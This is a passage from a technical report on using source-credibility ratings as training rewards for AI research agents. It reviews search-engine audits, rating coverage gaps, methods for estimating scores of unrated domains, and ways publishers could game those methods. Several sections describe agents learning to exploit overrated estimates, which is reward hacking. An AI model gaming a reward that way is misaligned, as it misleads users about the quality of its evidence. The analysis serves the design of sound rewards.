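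### Wikipedia, bing.com and a scale made for news

*Source Coverage and Citation Bias in LLM-based vs. Traditional Search Engines* (Zhang, Ye and colleagues, 2025) compares six AI search engines (ChatGPT, Gemini, Perplexity, Grok, Google's AI Mode and Microsoft's Copilot) with ordinary Google and Bing search on 55,936 queries. The queries came from topics trending in the United States in the summer of 2025, along with related questions and a set of controversial ones. Entertainment, society and sport were the largest categories.

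MBFC matched 29% of ChatGPT's sources, 16% to 20% of those from each of the other AI engines, 18% of Google's and 9% of Bing's. Zhang and colleagues call these percentages of domains, but the figures probably count repeated appearances of the same domain. The searches returned 124,287 distinct domains, and MBFC has only ever reviewed 10,808 sources, so it could have matched at most 9% of the distinct domains. The team counted 2,675 news domains in the results, about 2% of the total, so even a rating set that included all of them would leave nearly all the distinct domains without a score.

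The team converted MBFC's factual reporting scores, on which lower is better, to a scale from −10 (least factual) to 10 (most factual). If x is MBFC's score, the formula is:

10 − 20(x + 1) / 11

A converted score of 0 corresponds to an MBFC score of 4.5, where the Mixed range begins. Wikipedia's converted score was −0.9 (about 5.0 on MBFC's scale, or Mixed), and the search engine bing.com's was 6.3 (about 1.0, or High). For 51% of the ratings, the team had only a label such as High and used the average value for that label. The score for bing.com may be one of these estimates, since it is close to the middle of the High range.

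Wikipedia made up 32% of all rated appearances, so much of the comparison depends on its score. It made up 41% of the rated appearances for Gemini, which had the lowest credibility of the eight services. Bing had the highest, mainly because bing.com accounted for 28% of its rated sources and cambridge.org, with a score of 8.3, for another 9%. Many of the queries were single keywords, so the links to cambridge.org may have led mostly to its dictionary.

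If these scores became a reward from 0 to 1, Wikipedia would get 0.46 and bing.com 0.82. An agent would get a higher reward for citing a Bing page than for citing a Wikipedia article that lists its sources. The two scores don't measure the same thing, and neither shows whether a given page is good evidence for a claim. Each rating may still be defensible for MBFC's purposes. A cautious rater might well call Wikipedia's factual reporting Mixed because anyone can edit it, and a rater might judge a search engine by the news outlets it features.

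Zhang and colleagues suggest that citing more varied sources would improve credibility, since Gemini drew on so few. Wikipedia's score complicates this. If Wikipedia had the same score as bing.com, Gemini's average would rise by about 3.0 points (0.41 × 7.2), and the average across all services would rise by about 2.3. The averages therefore depend heavily on one judgement about a site that is not a news outlet, although the services' ranking depends on it less.

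Narrow coverage also makes the score for a single answer less reliable. In 62% of Gemini's responses, only one of the cited domains had an MBFC rating, so a reward that averaged the ratings and skipped unrated domains would score each of those responses on that domain alone.

### Four chat assistants and claims about particular countries

*Assessing Web Search Credibility and Response Groundedness in Chat Assistants*, a later audit by Vykopal and colleagues, measured credibility and support together. It used 100 claims that fact-checkers had already examined, 20 on each of five topics: health, climate change, US politics, the war in Ukraine, and local matters in various countries. The team worded each claim in six ways, three from a user who wanted to check it and three from a user who seemed to believe it. They put all 600 prompts to GPT-4o, GPT-5, Perplexity and Qwen Chat through their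 ordinary websites, with web search switched on.

They then classified the cited domains with MBFC's ratings of about 8,000 sites and their own categories for some other kinds of source. The credibility rate is the share of sources that MBFC rates Mostly Factual or better or that the team classified as credible. The non-credibility rate is the share of sources that are rated Low or Very Low or are satire.

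| Assistant | Credibility, all topics | Credibility, health | Credibility, local | Non-credibility, all topics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | 86.3% | 91.8% | 79.0% | 0.7% |
| Qwen Chat | 80.0% | 90.3% | 65.6% | 1.1% |
| GPT-4o | 75.2% | 82.4% | 69.3% | 2.3% |
| GPT-5 | 71.4% | 77.3% | 68.7% | 2.0% |

Local claims had the lowest credibility rate of the five topics for every assistant except GPT-5, which did slightly worse on US politics. The local claims included a rumour that tests had found harmful chemicals in a Kenyan milk brand, a statistic about drug use among Bulgarian pupils, and a supposed change to Turkey's driving licence rules. Most countries had only one or two claims, so the results can't show in which countries the assistants are weakest.

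The drop comes from sources that were neither credible nor non-credible, rather than from disinformation. Perplexity's share of these sources rose from about 8% for health claims to 21% for local claims, while its non-credibility rate fell from 0.7% to 0.1%. For Qwen Chat, the share of these sources was 32% on local claims. Such sources fall in the middle of the scale, and some of them may have had no rating.

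Vykopal and colleagues give two accounts of how they treat unrated sources. In the main text, they say they exclude unrated domains to avoid biasing the results. In the appendix, their formula gives these domains a score of 0, the same as a domain rated Mixed, and divides by the number of classified sources, which may or may not include them. The choice could matter a great deal for local claims. Suppose an assistant cites ten sources about the milk brand, of which four have good ratings, one is rated Mixed and five are Kenyan sites without a rating. Excluding the five gives a credibility rate of 80%, and including them gives 40%.

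If the published rates exclude unrated domains, the local results describe only the outlets that MBFC has reviewed, which may be the larger and more international ones. If the rates include unrated domains, the lower rates may be partly due to missing ratings rather than poor sources. The treatment of unrated domains also affects comparisons between assistants, because Qwen Chat cited the highest proportion of unrated sources.

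The same problem affects the team's measure of support. On local claims, GPT-5's cited sources supported 83% of its factual statements, but sources classed as credible supported only 64%, and non-credible ones supported 3%. A judge model assessed each class of source separately, so the figures can't be subtracted exactly. Still, much of the gap between 83% and 64% probably comes from pages that supported the statement but had a middling rating or none. Vykopal and colleagues trace some of the zero scores for credible support to sources that MBFC had not rated. A reward that counted only support from rated publishers would score those responses the same as responses whose citations supported nothing.

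### Sources that news ratings don't fit

The audits do not establish what the unrated sources were. Mehdizadeh, Khazaee and Hilbert (2025), in *Epistemic Substitution*, give a useful classification of sources. They sorted nearly 600,000 citations from 1,000 pairs of matching Wikipedia and Grokipedia articles into eight types. News is only one type, and the others include academic work, government documents, company publications, reports by campaign groups and think tanks, and posts by private individuals. They stress that the types describe who produced a source and do not rank its quality.

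Some researchers use types like these to decide where news ratings apply. DeVerna, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Require Curated Context for Reliable Political Fact-Checking*, analysed the sources that chatbots cited when judging political claims. They identified news sites from a list of more than 23,000 organisations and measured reliability with NewsGuard's scores. They identified government and educational sites mainly by address patterns such as .gov and .edu. This avoids judging a ministry by the standards of a newspaper but leaves it without a score, so a reward designer would need another measure.

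The office that runs a census is usually the best source for a country's population, and a newspaper that reports the figure probably copied it from there. A .gov pattern matches the US Census Bureau's address but not those of the German and French offices, destatis.de and insee.fr, which look like any other German or French site. DeVerna and colleagues added patterns for individual agencies. A reward that covered many countries would need a long list of such patterns, and any office missing from the list would count as an unknown site.

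A government domain doesn't guarantee accuracy either. Vykopal and colleagues treated government websites as credible in general, but the non-credible domain that GPT-5 and Qwen Chat cited most often was mid.ru, the site of Russia's foreign ministry. A single score for that domain can't reflect that it is an excellent source for the Russian government's statements about the war in Ukraine but a poor one for events there.

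Court records raise a similar difficulty because a court's site may hold both a judgment and the complaint that started the case. The complaint contains only one side's allegations, but it would get the same domain rating as the judgment, so an agent that reported an allegation as fact could earn full credit for its source. To prevent this, the judge model would have to check whether the report attributes the claim to the party that made it.

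Agents find much scientific work through databases and large publishers. PubMed, which indexes medical research, was among the ten most-cited domains for each of the four assistants. It contains records from thousands of journals, so a score for PubMed is a poor guide to the credibility of any one article. ResearchGate, where researchers upload their own papers, was among Qwen Chat's ten and hosts both published articles and unreviewed drafts. A better reward would take into account the journal, the kind of study and whether the paper has been retracted, which is information that exists for many papers but isn't part of a domain rating.

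Company documents can be the strongest or the weakest evidence, depending on the claim. *Deep FinResearch Bench* (2026), a test of AI-written investment reports, puts the US regulator's site sec.gov, Reuters, CNBC and companies' investor pages in its high-trust group, and X, Investing.com, Macrotrends and Seeking Alpha in its low-trust group. Giving company documents high trust suits questions about a company's revenue or debt, since the company first publishes those figures in its annual report, but it is much less suitable for questions about whether the company's product works. Companies also write most of the filings on sec.gov, so the regulator's name in the address doesn't mean that the regulator wrote or endorsed the text.

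This benchmark counts any address that starts with "investor." or "ir." as an investor page, which would be risky in training. The owner of a domain can create such an address in minutes, so the vinegar seller from the earlier example could move its kidney stone page there and join the high-trust group. The rule may work well for grading reports on listed companies, but as a reward it would encourage publishers to rename their pages and agents to look for them.

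Technical documentation has very little in common with news. The official manual for a programming language is normally the best source on how a function behaves, but it could lose points under NewsGuard's criteria because it has no opinion section to separate from its reporting and often names no authors, neither of which affects its accuracy. Its most common fault is describing an old version of the software, which a publisher's score would not reflect.

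Specialist blogs are the hardest case. Mehdizadeh and colleagues group personal blogs with tweets and forum comments because individuals write them outside an institution. That grouping is sensible as a description of origin, but a security researcher's blog may be the first and most detailed account of a software flaw, and news sites may later repeat it with errors. Raters are unlikely to review a blog with a few thousand readers, and scoring blogs low as a general rule would teach an agent to cite the later, less accurate version.

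A language model can fill these gaps by assessing every source, as Ben Avraham and colleagues have it do in DREAM. A manual or a court then gets a score, but that score still applies to the whole domain.

A citation's web address may suggest the wrong type of source. A CNN report can appear on YouTube, and a citation of a scholarly book may link to Google Books. Mehdizadeh and colleagues found this repeatedly in their pilot work and solved the problem by using the full reference to classify the work itself. Most research agents' citations contain little more than a link and an extract, so a reward would need an extra step to identify the work behind the link.

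Differences in how studies classify sources may help explain an apparent conflict over Grokipedia. Triedman and Mantzarlis found more academic domains among its most-cited sites than among Wikipedia's, whereas Mehdizadeh and colleagues found that it relies proportionally less on academic sources. Classifying sources by domain alone would miss a scholarly book on Google Books. The studies also used different articles and versions of Grokipedia, from October 2025 and September 2026, so classification may not fully explain the difference.

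### Countries and languages with few ratings

Coverage falls further outside a few large languages. Rönnback and colleagues collected more than 1.5 million search results in eight European countries, but NewsGuard's ratings for those countries covered only sites in English, German and French. The team therefore excluded the Netherlands, Poland, Slovakia, the Czech Republic and Hungary, which accounted for more than 60% of the results. Users of a research agent will still ask about countries that a study can leave out.

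Science Feedback's Consensus Credibility Scores are the broadest attempt to fill this gap, covering 24,118 domains in more than 100 countries. They combine lists from researchers, journalists, fact-checkers and Wikipedia's editors. A list qualifies if it meets three of five criteria, such as a transparent method, recognised expertise and a commitment to non-partisanship. Analysts convert every list to a scale from 0 to 1, then average each domain's scores. Science Feedback offers the data free to public-interest projects, so a commercial developer might need a separate agreement.

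Almost half of the domains in the set, 11,519, come from the scores from Lin and colleagues. A ranking of research centres adds up to 6,246 more, and a ranking of universities adds up to 892. Much of the set's added coverage of individual countries comes from local lists, which Science Feedback describes in a technical appendix.

| Country | Local list or lists | Entries | Scores given |
|---|---|---|---|
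| Czech Republic | Ratings by a fund for independent journalism | 1,244 | Six levels from 0 to 1 |
| Slovakia and Czech Republic | Konšpirátori.sk | 397 | 0, 0.3 or 0.8 |
| Italy | Three fact-checkers' blacklists | 366 | All 0 |
| Serbia, Hungary and Slovakia | Reports on misinformation by a research centre | 167 | All 0 |
| Philippines | Wikipedia's list of fake news websites | 152 | All 0 |
| Finland | One academic study | 26 | 0.15 or 0.85 |

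A Czech agent could learn from these scores to prefer a good newspaper to a mediocre one. The Philippines has about ten times as many people as the Czech Republic, but its only dedicated list includes only bad sites. International sources do provide scores for some reputable outlets. For example, the French weekly *Courrier International* describes 365 European publications, and an analyst converted those descriptions into numbers. This helps Italy and Hungary more than the Philippines, where a good outlet has a score only if a global rater such as MBFC has reviewed it.

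The scores also come from different kinds of judgement. Local experts rated the accuracy of 162 European outlets in a survey. Another 211 outlets get a score of 1 because at least half of the people in an audience survey trusted them and fewer than a quarter did not. The same score can therefore reflect expert opinion of an outlet's accuracy in one country and public trust in another. Science Feedback recommends sorting domains into five broad bands instead of relying on exact scores. A reward based on these bands would hide some of this inconsistency but not remove it.

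Every listed university and research centre gets the maximum score of 1 from its ranking, on the assumption that leading institutions publish credible information. But the university ranking measures academic excellence, not the accuracy of web pages, and the same score applies to a statistics department's data and a press release that exaggerates a study of mice. Averaging also favours these institutions. A newspaper that five organisations have assessed will rarely get the maximum from all of them, so its average might be 0.85, while a university that appears only in the ranking averages 1. An agent would therefore get a higher reward for citing almost any page at a leading university than for citing a carefully edited newspaper article on the same subject.

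Suppose an agent researches the Kenyan milk rumour during training, and eight attempts form one GRPO group. Seven cite the national standards agency and local newspapers, none of which has a rating in this example, and one cites a short Reuters story. If unrated domains count as 0.5 and Reuters as 1.0, the seven reports with local sources get a source score of 0.5 and the Reuters report gets 1.0. With everything else equal, GRPO gives the Reuters report an advantage of about +2.6 and the others about −0.4 each. If all eight had used local sources, the ratings would not have affected training. The ratings can therefore only push the agent towards the foreign source, even if a local newspaper investigated the rumour first and in more detail.

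Lists that contain only bad sites make this worse. Suppose an agent cites ten local outlets from one country, of which one is blacklisted and nine are sound but unrated. Their average score is 0.45, while a typical international newspaper might score 0.9. An agent that can't yet tell the local outlets apart would learn to avoid all of them. Training changes the same parameters whatever the question, so a habit learned from well-covered American topics could also spread to questions about Kenya or the Philippines.

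The reward for support would limit this bias. Reuters can replace a local source only for facts it has reported, and rubrics may require details that appear only in the local press. The agent would probably keep citing local sources for those details and switch to foreign ones for everything else. Over time, its searches might also shift towards English. Users would get reports about their own country based on foreign reporting, with fewer of the names, documents and disagreements that local journalists know about.

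A blacklist does less harm if the reward uses it only to reject known bad sites. With a per-claim gate that lets unrated domains pass, the nine sound outlets would get full credit for support and only the blacklisted one would lose it. The agent would have no reason to replace a Kenyan newspaper with Reuters, but the gate would also pass a Kenyan hoax site that nobody had listed.

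## Prediction studies: estimating scores for unrated domains

A program trained on sites that experts have rated could estimate scores for the rest of the web, so a hoax site that nobody has rated could still get a low score. Researchers have tried three kinds of evidence for these estimates: links between sites, each site's articles and public records, and the information a language model already has about a site. To test a method, they usually leave some rated domains out of the training data and compare its estimates for them with the experts' scores.

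### Links between sites

Link-based methods assume that respectable sites tend to link to one another. For *Reliability Estimation of News Media Sources*, Burdisso and colleagues mapped the links among 17,057 English-language news sites, using 103 million articles. Sites known to be reliable start with a value of +1, sites known to be unreliable start with −1, and all others start with 0. The program then recalculates every site's score until the scores settle:

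ρ(s) = r(s) + γ Σ P(s′, s) ρ(s′)

Here r(s) is the starting value of site s, ρ(s′) is the score of a site s′ that links to it, and P(s′, s) is the share of links from s′ that go to s. The discount γ makes distant sites count for less, and values below 0.5 worked best.

Suppose γ is 0.4 and a local newspaper has no label. A site with a score of +1 sends 20% of its links to the newspaper, and a site with a score of −1 sends 50%. The newspaper's score is 0.4 × (0.20 − 0.50) = −0.12, and the program classifies it as unreliable because the score is not above zero. If the newspaper sends half of its links to a blog, it adds only 0.4 × 0.5 × −0.12 = −0.024 to the blog's score.

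This method classified 82% of held-out sites correctly, a modest gain over the 77% that calling every site reliable would have scored. Scoring sites by their outgoing links was only 70% accurate, so incoming links are more informative. Much of the difficulty came from sites of mixed quality, which the team counted as unreliable. Without them, accuracy rose to 92%, but calling every site reliable would then have scored 91%.

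The paper's best-known result is a rank correlation of 0.80 with NewsGuard's scores for 85 sites. (A rank correlation compares the order of the sites and ignores the size of the gaps between their scores.) But the program had already received those sites' reliable or unreliable labels. When Burdisso and colleagues removed the labels, the correlation fell to 0.67, which is the relevant figure for an unrated domain.

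*CrediBench* (Kondrup, Sabry and colleagues, 2025) extended the idea from news sites to the wider web. Its map of the web for December 2024 has 45 million domains and a billion links. The researchers trained graph neural networks to predict the PC1 scores from Lin and colleagues. These networks give each domain a set of numbers, combine them with the numbers of linked domains, and learn to turn the result into a score. A separate model used text from up to six documents per domain, the three longest and the three shortest.

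The team later combined links and text, with results on CrediNet's *CrediBench Leaderboard*. The table shows how often each method correctly classified held-out domains as credible or not, and its average error in predicting PC1. The errors for links alone and text alone come from the original paper.

| Method | Correct classifications | Average error |
|---|---|---|
| Links and text | 83.6% | 0.112 |
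| Links only | 68.9% | 0.129 |
| Text only | 63.2% | 0.137 |
| Language model with the address and web search | 54.4% | 0.158 |
| Language model with the address only | 52.8% | 0.162 |
| Same answer for every domain | 53.0% | 0.167 |

Links and text clearly work better together. An accuracy of 83.6% is also more impressive here than in the news study, since roughly half the domains in the test set are credible. The estimate is weaker as a numerical score. Its average error is only a third smaller than the error from giving every domain the mean score, and is about as large as the PC1 gap between the *New York Times* and the *Guardian*. The largest error was 0.54. An estimate like this could support a low gate, but not a reward that distinguishes between two decent publishers.

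Some of the target scores are themselves imputed, so for those domains the network learns to imitate another statistical model.

Obscure sites are also a problem for any link-based method. Kondrup and colleagues dropped domains with three or fewer links, which removed two-thirds of the 132.5 million they started with. In the news study, a site with no label and no incoming links keeps a score of 0. That score should mean "unknown", but it falls on the unreliable side of the cut-off.

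### Prominence and accuracy

PageRank, the algorithm Google built its search engine on, gives a page a high score if many other high-scoring pages link to it. It uses no judgements about reliability, yet it had a rank correlation of 0.54 with NewsGuard's scores in the news study. PageRank was also the most useful input in *A data-driven approach to supporting fact-checking and mitigating misinformation and disinformation* (2026), an *EPJ Data Science* study that predicts expert ratings from features of each domain. The study's model performed moderately on its own test data and well on independent datasets. Models usually do worse on outside data, so the independent datasets may have contained more clear-cut cases.

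The correlation makes sense because well-known news organisations can usually afford editors, and people link to them often. But PageRank counts a link the same way whether the writer is recommending a page, mocking it or advertising it. Burdisso and colleagues mention gossip sites and the satirical newspaper *The Onion* as popular but unreliable sites.

*AuthorityBench* (Yao, Zhang and Bi, 2026) tested whether language models can recognise authoritative sources, using PageRank as the correct answer for 10,000 domains. The best of five models, Qwen3-32B, produced rankings that had a correlation of 0.75 with PageRank when given only the domains' names. This shows that the model can identify prominent sites, but it is little evidence that the model can identify accurate ones. Yao and colleagues acknowledge that a respected academic blog may have a lower PageRank than a news aggregator while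 being the better authority on its subject, and that some official sites score too low because few sites link to them.

The same model was much worse at close comparisons. It picked the higher-ranked domain in 99% of pairs that were more than five levels apart on a ten-level scale, but in only 36% of pairs less than two levels apart. That is below chance, so the model probably gave many of the close pairs equal scores, which would count as errors. Seeing text from the two sites raised its accuracy on close pairs to 75%, but the extra text made its rankings worse when it had to rank a whole list of domains.

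A second test gives some reason to care about prominence anyway. The team collected 120 yes-or-no questions on subjects such as medicine and current affairs, each with ten web pages. Qwen3-14B answered 58% correctly using all the pages, 52% using only the page it had judged most relevant, and 77% using only the page whose address it had judged most authoritative. But the team deliberately mixed prominent and obscure sources, and chose subjects on which obscure sites often mislead. The gain would probably be smaller on subjects such as software or local government, where a little-known site may have the best answer.

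### Articles and site records

Even a new site, which has few links, has articles. DCEF, the system in *Can temporal article-level credibility signals improve domain-level credibility prediction?*, scores a domain from its articles without knowing the domain's name. Eldifrawi and colleagues tested it on 25,141 articles from 300 domains, of which MBFC rated a third low, a third medium and a third high.

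DCEF works as follows:

1. A language model, Llama 3.3, compares each article with the results of a Google search and labels it factual, mixed or misleading.
2. The same model decides whether the article is politically biased, whether it uses propaganda techniques, and whether its headline is deceptive.
3. Each article gets a weight of 1 / (Y − y + 1), where y is its year of publication and Y is the year of the domain's newest article.
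4. The program adds up the weights for each label and converts them into shares, such as the weighted share of factual articles.
5. A small decision tree, which is a series of yes-or-no tests on those shares, rates the domain low, medium or high.

It agreed with MBFC on 88% of domains, compared with 83% when every article counted equally. The shares of factual and non-propagandistic articles contributed most to the decision, and the quality of the page design contributed nothing.

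Eldifrawi and colleagues also trained the tree on 240 domains and tested it on 60 whose articles were newer than Llama 3.3. Half of those 60 had not existed when the model was released. DCEF matched MBFC on 92% of the 60 domains, and GPT-5.5, relying on its own knowledge of them, matched on 56%. This is the best evidence here that a program can assess a site with no reputation, although 60 domains is a small test and GPT-5.5 had much less information.

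The errors came from domains with few articles, and the program made no mistakes on domains with eight or more. For act.tv it had one article from 2025 and four from 2016. The 2025 article had a weight of 1 and the others 0.1 each, so it made up 1 / 1.4, or 71%, of the total weight. Llama wrongly labelled that article factual, and the site's rating rose from medium to high. The dataset had only one Fox News article, which was harmless, so the program rated Fox News high, while MBFC rates it low.

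DCEF scores a site by checking eight of its articles, which takes 32 judgements from a language model, plus searches. A developer with the resources to do this could check the page that the agent cited instead, but the domain score can be reused for every later citation of that site. As with other domain scores, a reliable site may still contain a bad page.

Loth, Kappes and Pahl (2026), in *CRED-1*, use no article text. Their formula combines public records about a domain:

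S = 0.50 × category + 0.15 × Iffy score + 0.15 × fact-checks + 0.05 × popularity + 0.05 × age

The category score comes from two existing lists of problematic sites, the Iffy index and OpenSources. It is 0 for fake news, 0.1 for conspiracy sites, 0.2 for unreliable sites, 0.3 for satire, 0.5 for mixed sites and 1 for reliable ones. The popularity score depends on a site's rank among the million most visited, and the age score reaches its maximum at 20 years. If a record is missing, its weight goes to the category score.

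Under this last rule, a fake news site's score could rise when one of its claims is fact-checked. Only 67 of the 2,672 domains have any fact-checked claims, and the others seem to count as missing that record. A fake news site with no fact-checked claims would then get 0.15 × 0 = 0 for this part of the formula, while the same site with one would get 0.15 × 0.82 = 0.12.

Every domain in CRED-1 was already on one of the two lists, so it doesn't really predict scores for unrated sites. Only eight of its domains count as reliable. Loth and colleagues did not test the formula on held-out domains, and they warn users not to treat a site's absence from the data as a sign of reliability. Their most useful finding is that the listed domains have a median age of 14 years. Age may help identify phishing sites, which tend to be new, but it would not expose a site that has promoted a health hoax for years.

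### Asking a language model about a domain

The simplest method is to give a language model a domain name and ask for a score. Some evaluations of research agents already do this, including DREAM, which uses it for source authority. *Accuracy and Political Bias of News Source Credibility Ratings* (Yang and Menczer, 2023) compared such scores with expert ratings for 7,523 domains. The 2025 version of the study covers nine models from OpenAI, Google and Meta. Each model had to give a score from 0 to 1, or −1 if it did not know the site.

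The models' scores had an average rank correlation of 0.50 with the experts' and 0.79 with one another's. Yang and Menczer suggest that the models learned from much the same text. If so, asking several models is less helpful than it sounds. Averaging nine raters that agree this closely would raise the correlation with experts only to about:

0.50 × √(9 / (1 + 8 × 0.79)) = 0.55

A correlation of 0.50 is compatible with the leaderboard result, where a language model did no better than giving every domain the same answer. A model, like a human rater, can rank domains roughly correctly but score them too high or too low overall. For example, if it scored every site between 0.6 and 0.9, a cut-off of 0.5 would pass them all.

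All nine models were less likely to rate unpopular sites, where ratings are most needed, and only 41% of the domains got a score from every model. Among models from the same company, larger ones refused more often and smaller ones made more mistakes. Five of the nine confused aldf.com, the site of the American Lyme Disease Foundation, with the site of the Animal Legal Defense Fund. If a model refuses, a reward can treat the domain as unrated, but an invented answer is harder to catch. When Eldifrawi and colleagues asked Google's Gemma 3 about gooddaytemple.com, which MBFC rates low, it described a nonexistent Californian charity with a four-star rating and gave the site a medium score.

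The models also showed a political skew. Yang and Menczer subtracted the expert rating from each model's score for left- and right-leaning American outlets, and found that seven of the nine models favoured the left-leaning ones. This skew is in addition to any bias in the expert ratings. Telling the models to answer as political independents generally reduced the skew and brought their scores closer to the experts'. When told to answer as Republicans, every model favoured right-leaning outlets.

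Giving the model more to read helps with some sites. In *Decoding AI Judgment*, Loru, Nudo and colleagues (2025) gave three models the homepage text of 2,302 English-language news sites. Depending on the model, they agreed with NewsGuard on 85% to 97% of the unreliable sites. They were less accurate on reliable sites, a third of which GPT-4o mini called unreliable. This error was most common for right-leaning outlets, so training an agent on such scores would discourage it from citing some right-leaning sources that even NewsGuard, which has been accused of bias against conservatives, considers reliable.

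These models date from 2024, and newer ones probably know more sites, but newer and larger models still misclassify many domains. GPT-5.5 sorted DCEF's 300 domains into low, medium and high credibility with 59% accuracy, even when given each domain's name and up to five of its articles.

### Sites that raters would not have chosen

Holding domains out of training tests a method only on sites that a rater chose to assess, and the sites that no rater chose are of a different kind. Kondrup and colleagues acknowledge that their labels favour news, which is only part of what research agents cite. They have about 11,500 labelled domains for a map of 45 million, or one in 3,900.

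The difference could be large. Suppose a method is correct for 84% of news sites but only 50% of other sites, which is no better than chance, and that a fifth of the unrated domains an agent cites are news sites. Its overall accuracy on those domains would be 0.2 × 84% + 0.8 × 50% = 57%. The 50% is an assumption, since none of these studies measured accuracy on other sites, and the true figure could be much higher.

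These methods are likely to have trouble with some domains. A programming manual attracts thousands of links because people use it, while a court's archive may attract very few. DCEF checks for propaganda and misleading headlines, so it would probably rate a table of population figures highly because it contains neither. It might also give a high rating to a dull page of wrong figures if the Google search found nothing to contradict them. Language models may recognise a national statistics office but not a security researcher's blog.

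Testing the estimates properly would not be very expensive. A developer could draw 300 domains at random from the unrated ones its agent cites, have specialists judge them, and compare their judgements with the estimates. A sample of that size would measure an accuracy of around 84% to within about four percentage points.

Even that test would only describe the agent before training. Once the estimates are part of the reward, the agent can increase its reward by citing domains that they overrate. An average error of 0.112 corresponds to a standard deviation of about 0.14 if the errors are normally distributed. If ten equally good sites could support a claim and the agent learned to cite the one with the highest estimate, that estimate would be too high by about 0.22 on average. In practice, the sites will differ in quality, and the agent may choose a poor site whose estimate is too high over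 a good one.

### What a publisher could buy or fake

Publishers had little reason to deceive these programs when the researchers tested them. They would have more reason if the estimates affected which sites AI agents cite, and they control or can buy most of the inputs.

| Input | What an interested publisher could do |
|---|---|
| Incoming links | Pay for links, or buy other sites and link from them |
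| Articles | Publish harmless articles in bulk, perhaps written by AI |
| Publication dates | Give old dates to false articles |
| Homepage text | Adopt a neutral tone and drop the sensational headlines |
| Domain age | Buy an old domain |
| Fact-check record | Move to a domain that has none |
| A language model's knowledge | Create fake review sites, or choose a name close to a respected one |

The formula in the news study is especially vulnerable to bought links because it uses the share of a site's links and ignores the site's size. With γ at 0.4, a large newspaper that sends 0.1% of its links to a site adds only 0.0004 to that site's score. If the site's owner buys the domain of a defunct local newspaper that is still labelled reliable, and points all its links to the site, this adds 0.4, a thousand times as much. A hoax site could also lower the score of an unlabelled rival by linking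 only to it. Old domains are easy enough to find. *Historical PageRank vs Modern Trust Score* (2026), a post on a forum for online businesses, describes an expired domain with a strong PageRank and signs of spam among its links. The writer thought it a risky purchase, but was judging it as an investment, not as a way to manipulate a reward.

Publishers can easily change the publication dates on their articles. Suppose a site publishes 40 misleading articles and 10 factual ones in 2026. DCEF would put its factual share at 20%. If the publisher changed the dates on the misleading articles to 2016, each would have a weight of 1/11, and the factual share would rise to 10 / (10 + 40/11), or 73%. A developer could block this by using the date a web archive first saved each page.

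Fake reviews are harder to guard against, because a language model has no record of where it learned about a site. Yang and Menczer raise the possibility of such reviews but don't test how many it would take to change a rating. Little-known domains are probably the easiest targets, since there are few genuine descriptions of them to outweigh the fake ones.

Combining several inputs would make cheating harder, because a publisher would have to fake all of them. A developer could also keep the estimates out of the reward and use them to decide which of an agent's most-cited unrated domains a human should assess first. Fooling the program would then only delay a publisher's assessment. *A data-driven approach to supporting fact-checking and mitigating misinformation and disinformation* proposes a similar use for its model, which is to help platforms and researchers prioritise their checks.

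## Case evidence: weak pages on highly rated domains

Even an accurate domain rating can be too high or too low for a particular page. Lin and colleagues, who compiled PC1, acknowledge that domain ratings assume uniform quality within a site, which is "rarely (and perhaps never) the case". The *New York Times* has a high PC1, but they note that its coverage can lean left even when the facts are right. Low-rated sites often republish Associated Press articles, so an agent that cites a copy would lose reward for using sound text.

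Researchers who rate publishers instead of individual items accept the loss of precision because paying professionals to check every item would be extremely slow and expensive. This is reasonable for a study of millions of shared links, where many of the errors cancel out. But a research agent chooses its own pages, and if it tends to choose weak ones, the errors accumulate.

### How much pages on one domain differ

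Lin and colleagues excluded twelve of their 11,520 domains from the analysis because people do not usually think of them as news sites. They are the blogging services Medium, WordPress and Blogspot; the social networks Facebook and Gettr; the portals Yahoo and MSN; and YouTube, Apple, Google, radio.com and go.com. The owners of most of these domains write little of what appears on them. YouTube carries videos from both broadcasters and hoaxers, and Yahoo republishes articles from many outlets. A designer should still check the downloaded file for these domains, since Xu and colleagues found a PC1 of 0.41 for Facebook.

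The best page-level evidence on ordinary publishers comes from Science Feedback, whose analysts merged six databases of assessed pages. The databases held about 82,000 entries before the analysts removed duplicates and links to social media. A page marked false usually adds 2 points to its domain's total, a page marked as missing context adds 0.2, and a page marked true subtracts 2. Some databases don't grade severity, so each of their entries adds 1. The analysts divide the total by the domain's monthly visitors, in millions, and convert the result as follows.

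| Points per million monthly visitors | Score |
|---|---|
| Below 0.05 | 1 |
| 0.05 to 0.1 | 0.75 |
| 0.1 to 0.25 | 0.625 |
| 0.25 to 0.45 | 0.5 |
| 0.45 to 0.6 | 0.375 |
| 0.6 to 1.5 | 0.25 |
| 1.5 or more | 0 |

Suppose a broadcaster with a billion monthly visitors has 40 pages marked false and 60 marked as missing context. Its total is 92 points, or 0.092 per million visitors, so it scores 0.75. A small site with two million monthly visitors and five false pages has 5 points per million and scores 0. Dividing by visitors is a fair way to estimate how often an ordinary reader meets misinformation. But the broadcaster has eight times as many false pages, and an agent can find any of them through a search query, however few people read them. A designer would learn more by dividing by the number of pages each site has published, which the analysts did not record.

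A site can also get the maximum score when half of its assessed pages are marked false, because pages marked true are subtracted from the total. For example, 30 pages marked false and 30 marked true give a total of zero. The analysts also dropped domains with fewer than five assessed pages, which left 1,571 domains.

The BBC's 100-plus entries in this data are therefore hard to interpret. Some may be pages that fact-checkers marked true, and even a hundred false pages would be a tiny share of what the BBC has published. The count shows that a generally trustworthy publisher has pages that an agent shouldn't rely on, but not how common they are.

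A sample of articles gives a rough idea of how common weak pages are. Ad Fontes Media's *Forbes Bias and Reliability* lists reliability scores for 25 recent *Forbes* articles. Twenty-four score between 36 and 47.67 on the 64-point scale. The other, about a lawsuit that Donald Trump dropped against the US tax agency, scores 13, and Ad Fontes Media regards anything below 24 as generally problematic. That article lowers the plain average only from 42.8 to 41.6. *Forbes* has an overall score of 39.98, or 0.62 on a scale from 0 to 1, and a citation of any of the 25 articles would earn the same 0.62.

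One weak article in 25 is 4%, but the sample is so small that the true share could be anywhere from about 0.1% to 20%. Ad Fontes Media also picks articles that a site displays prominently. None of the 25 headlines looks like a sponsored article or a product review, though a search for a particular claim might easily bring up such pages.

### Pages from outside the newsroom

Many weak pages on good domains are hosted pages, meaning pages that the rated editorial staff did not produce or check. *Forbes* has several kinds, including pages by outside contributors. According to *Big Business* (2023), an investigation by the journalism magazine CJR, *Forbes* had around 200 people in its newsroom and at least 2,000 outside contributors, hundreds of whom published on the site every day. Joshua Benton of Nieman Journalism Lab, quoted by Talking Biz News, describes the contributors as "barely vetted,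 unedited" and says that some were paid more if their pages attracted enough traffic.

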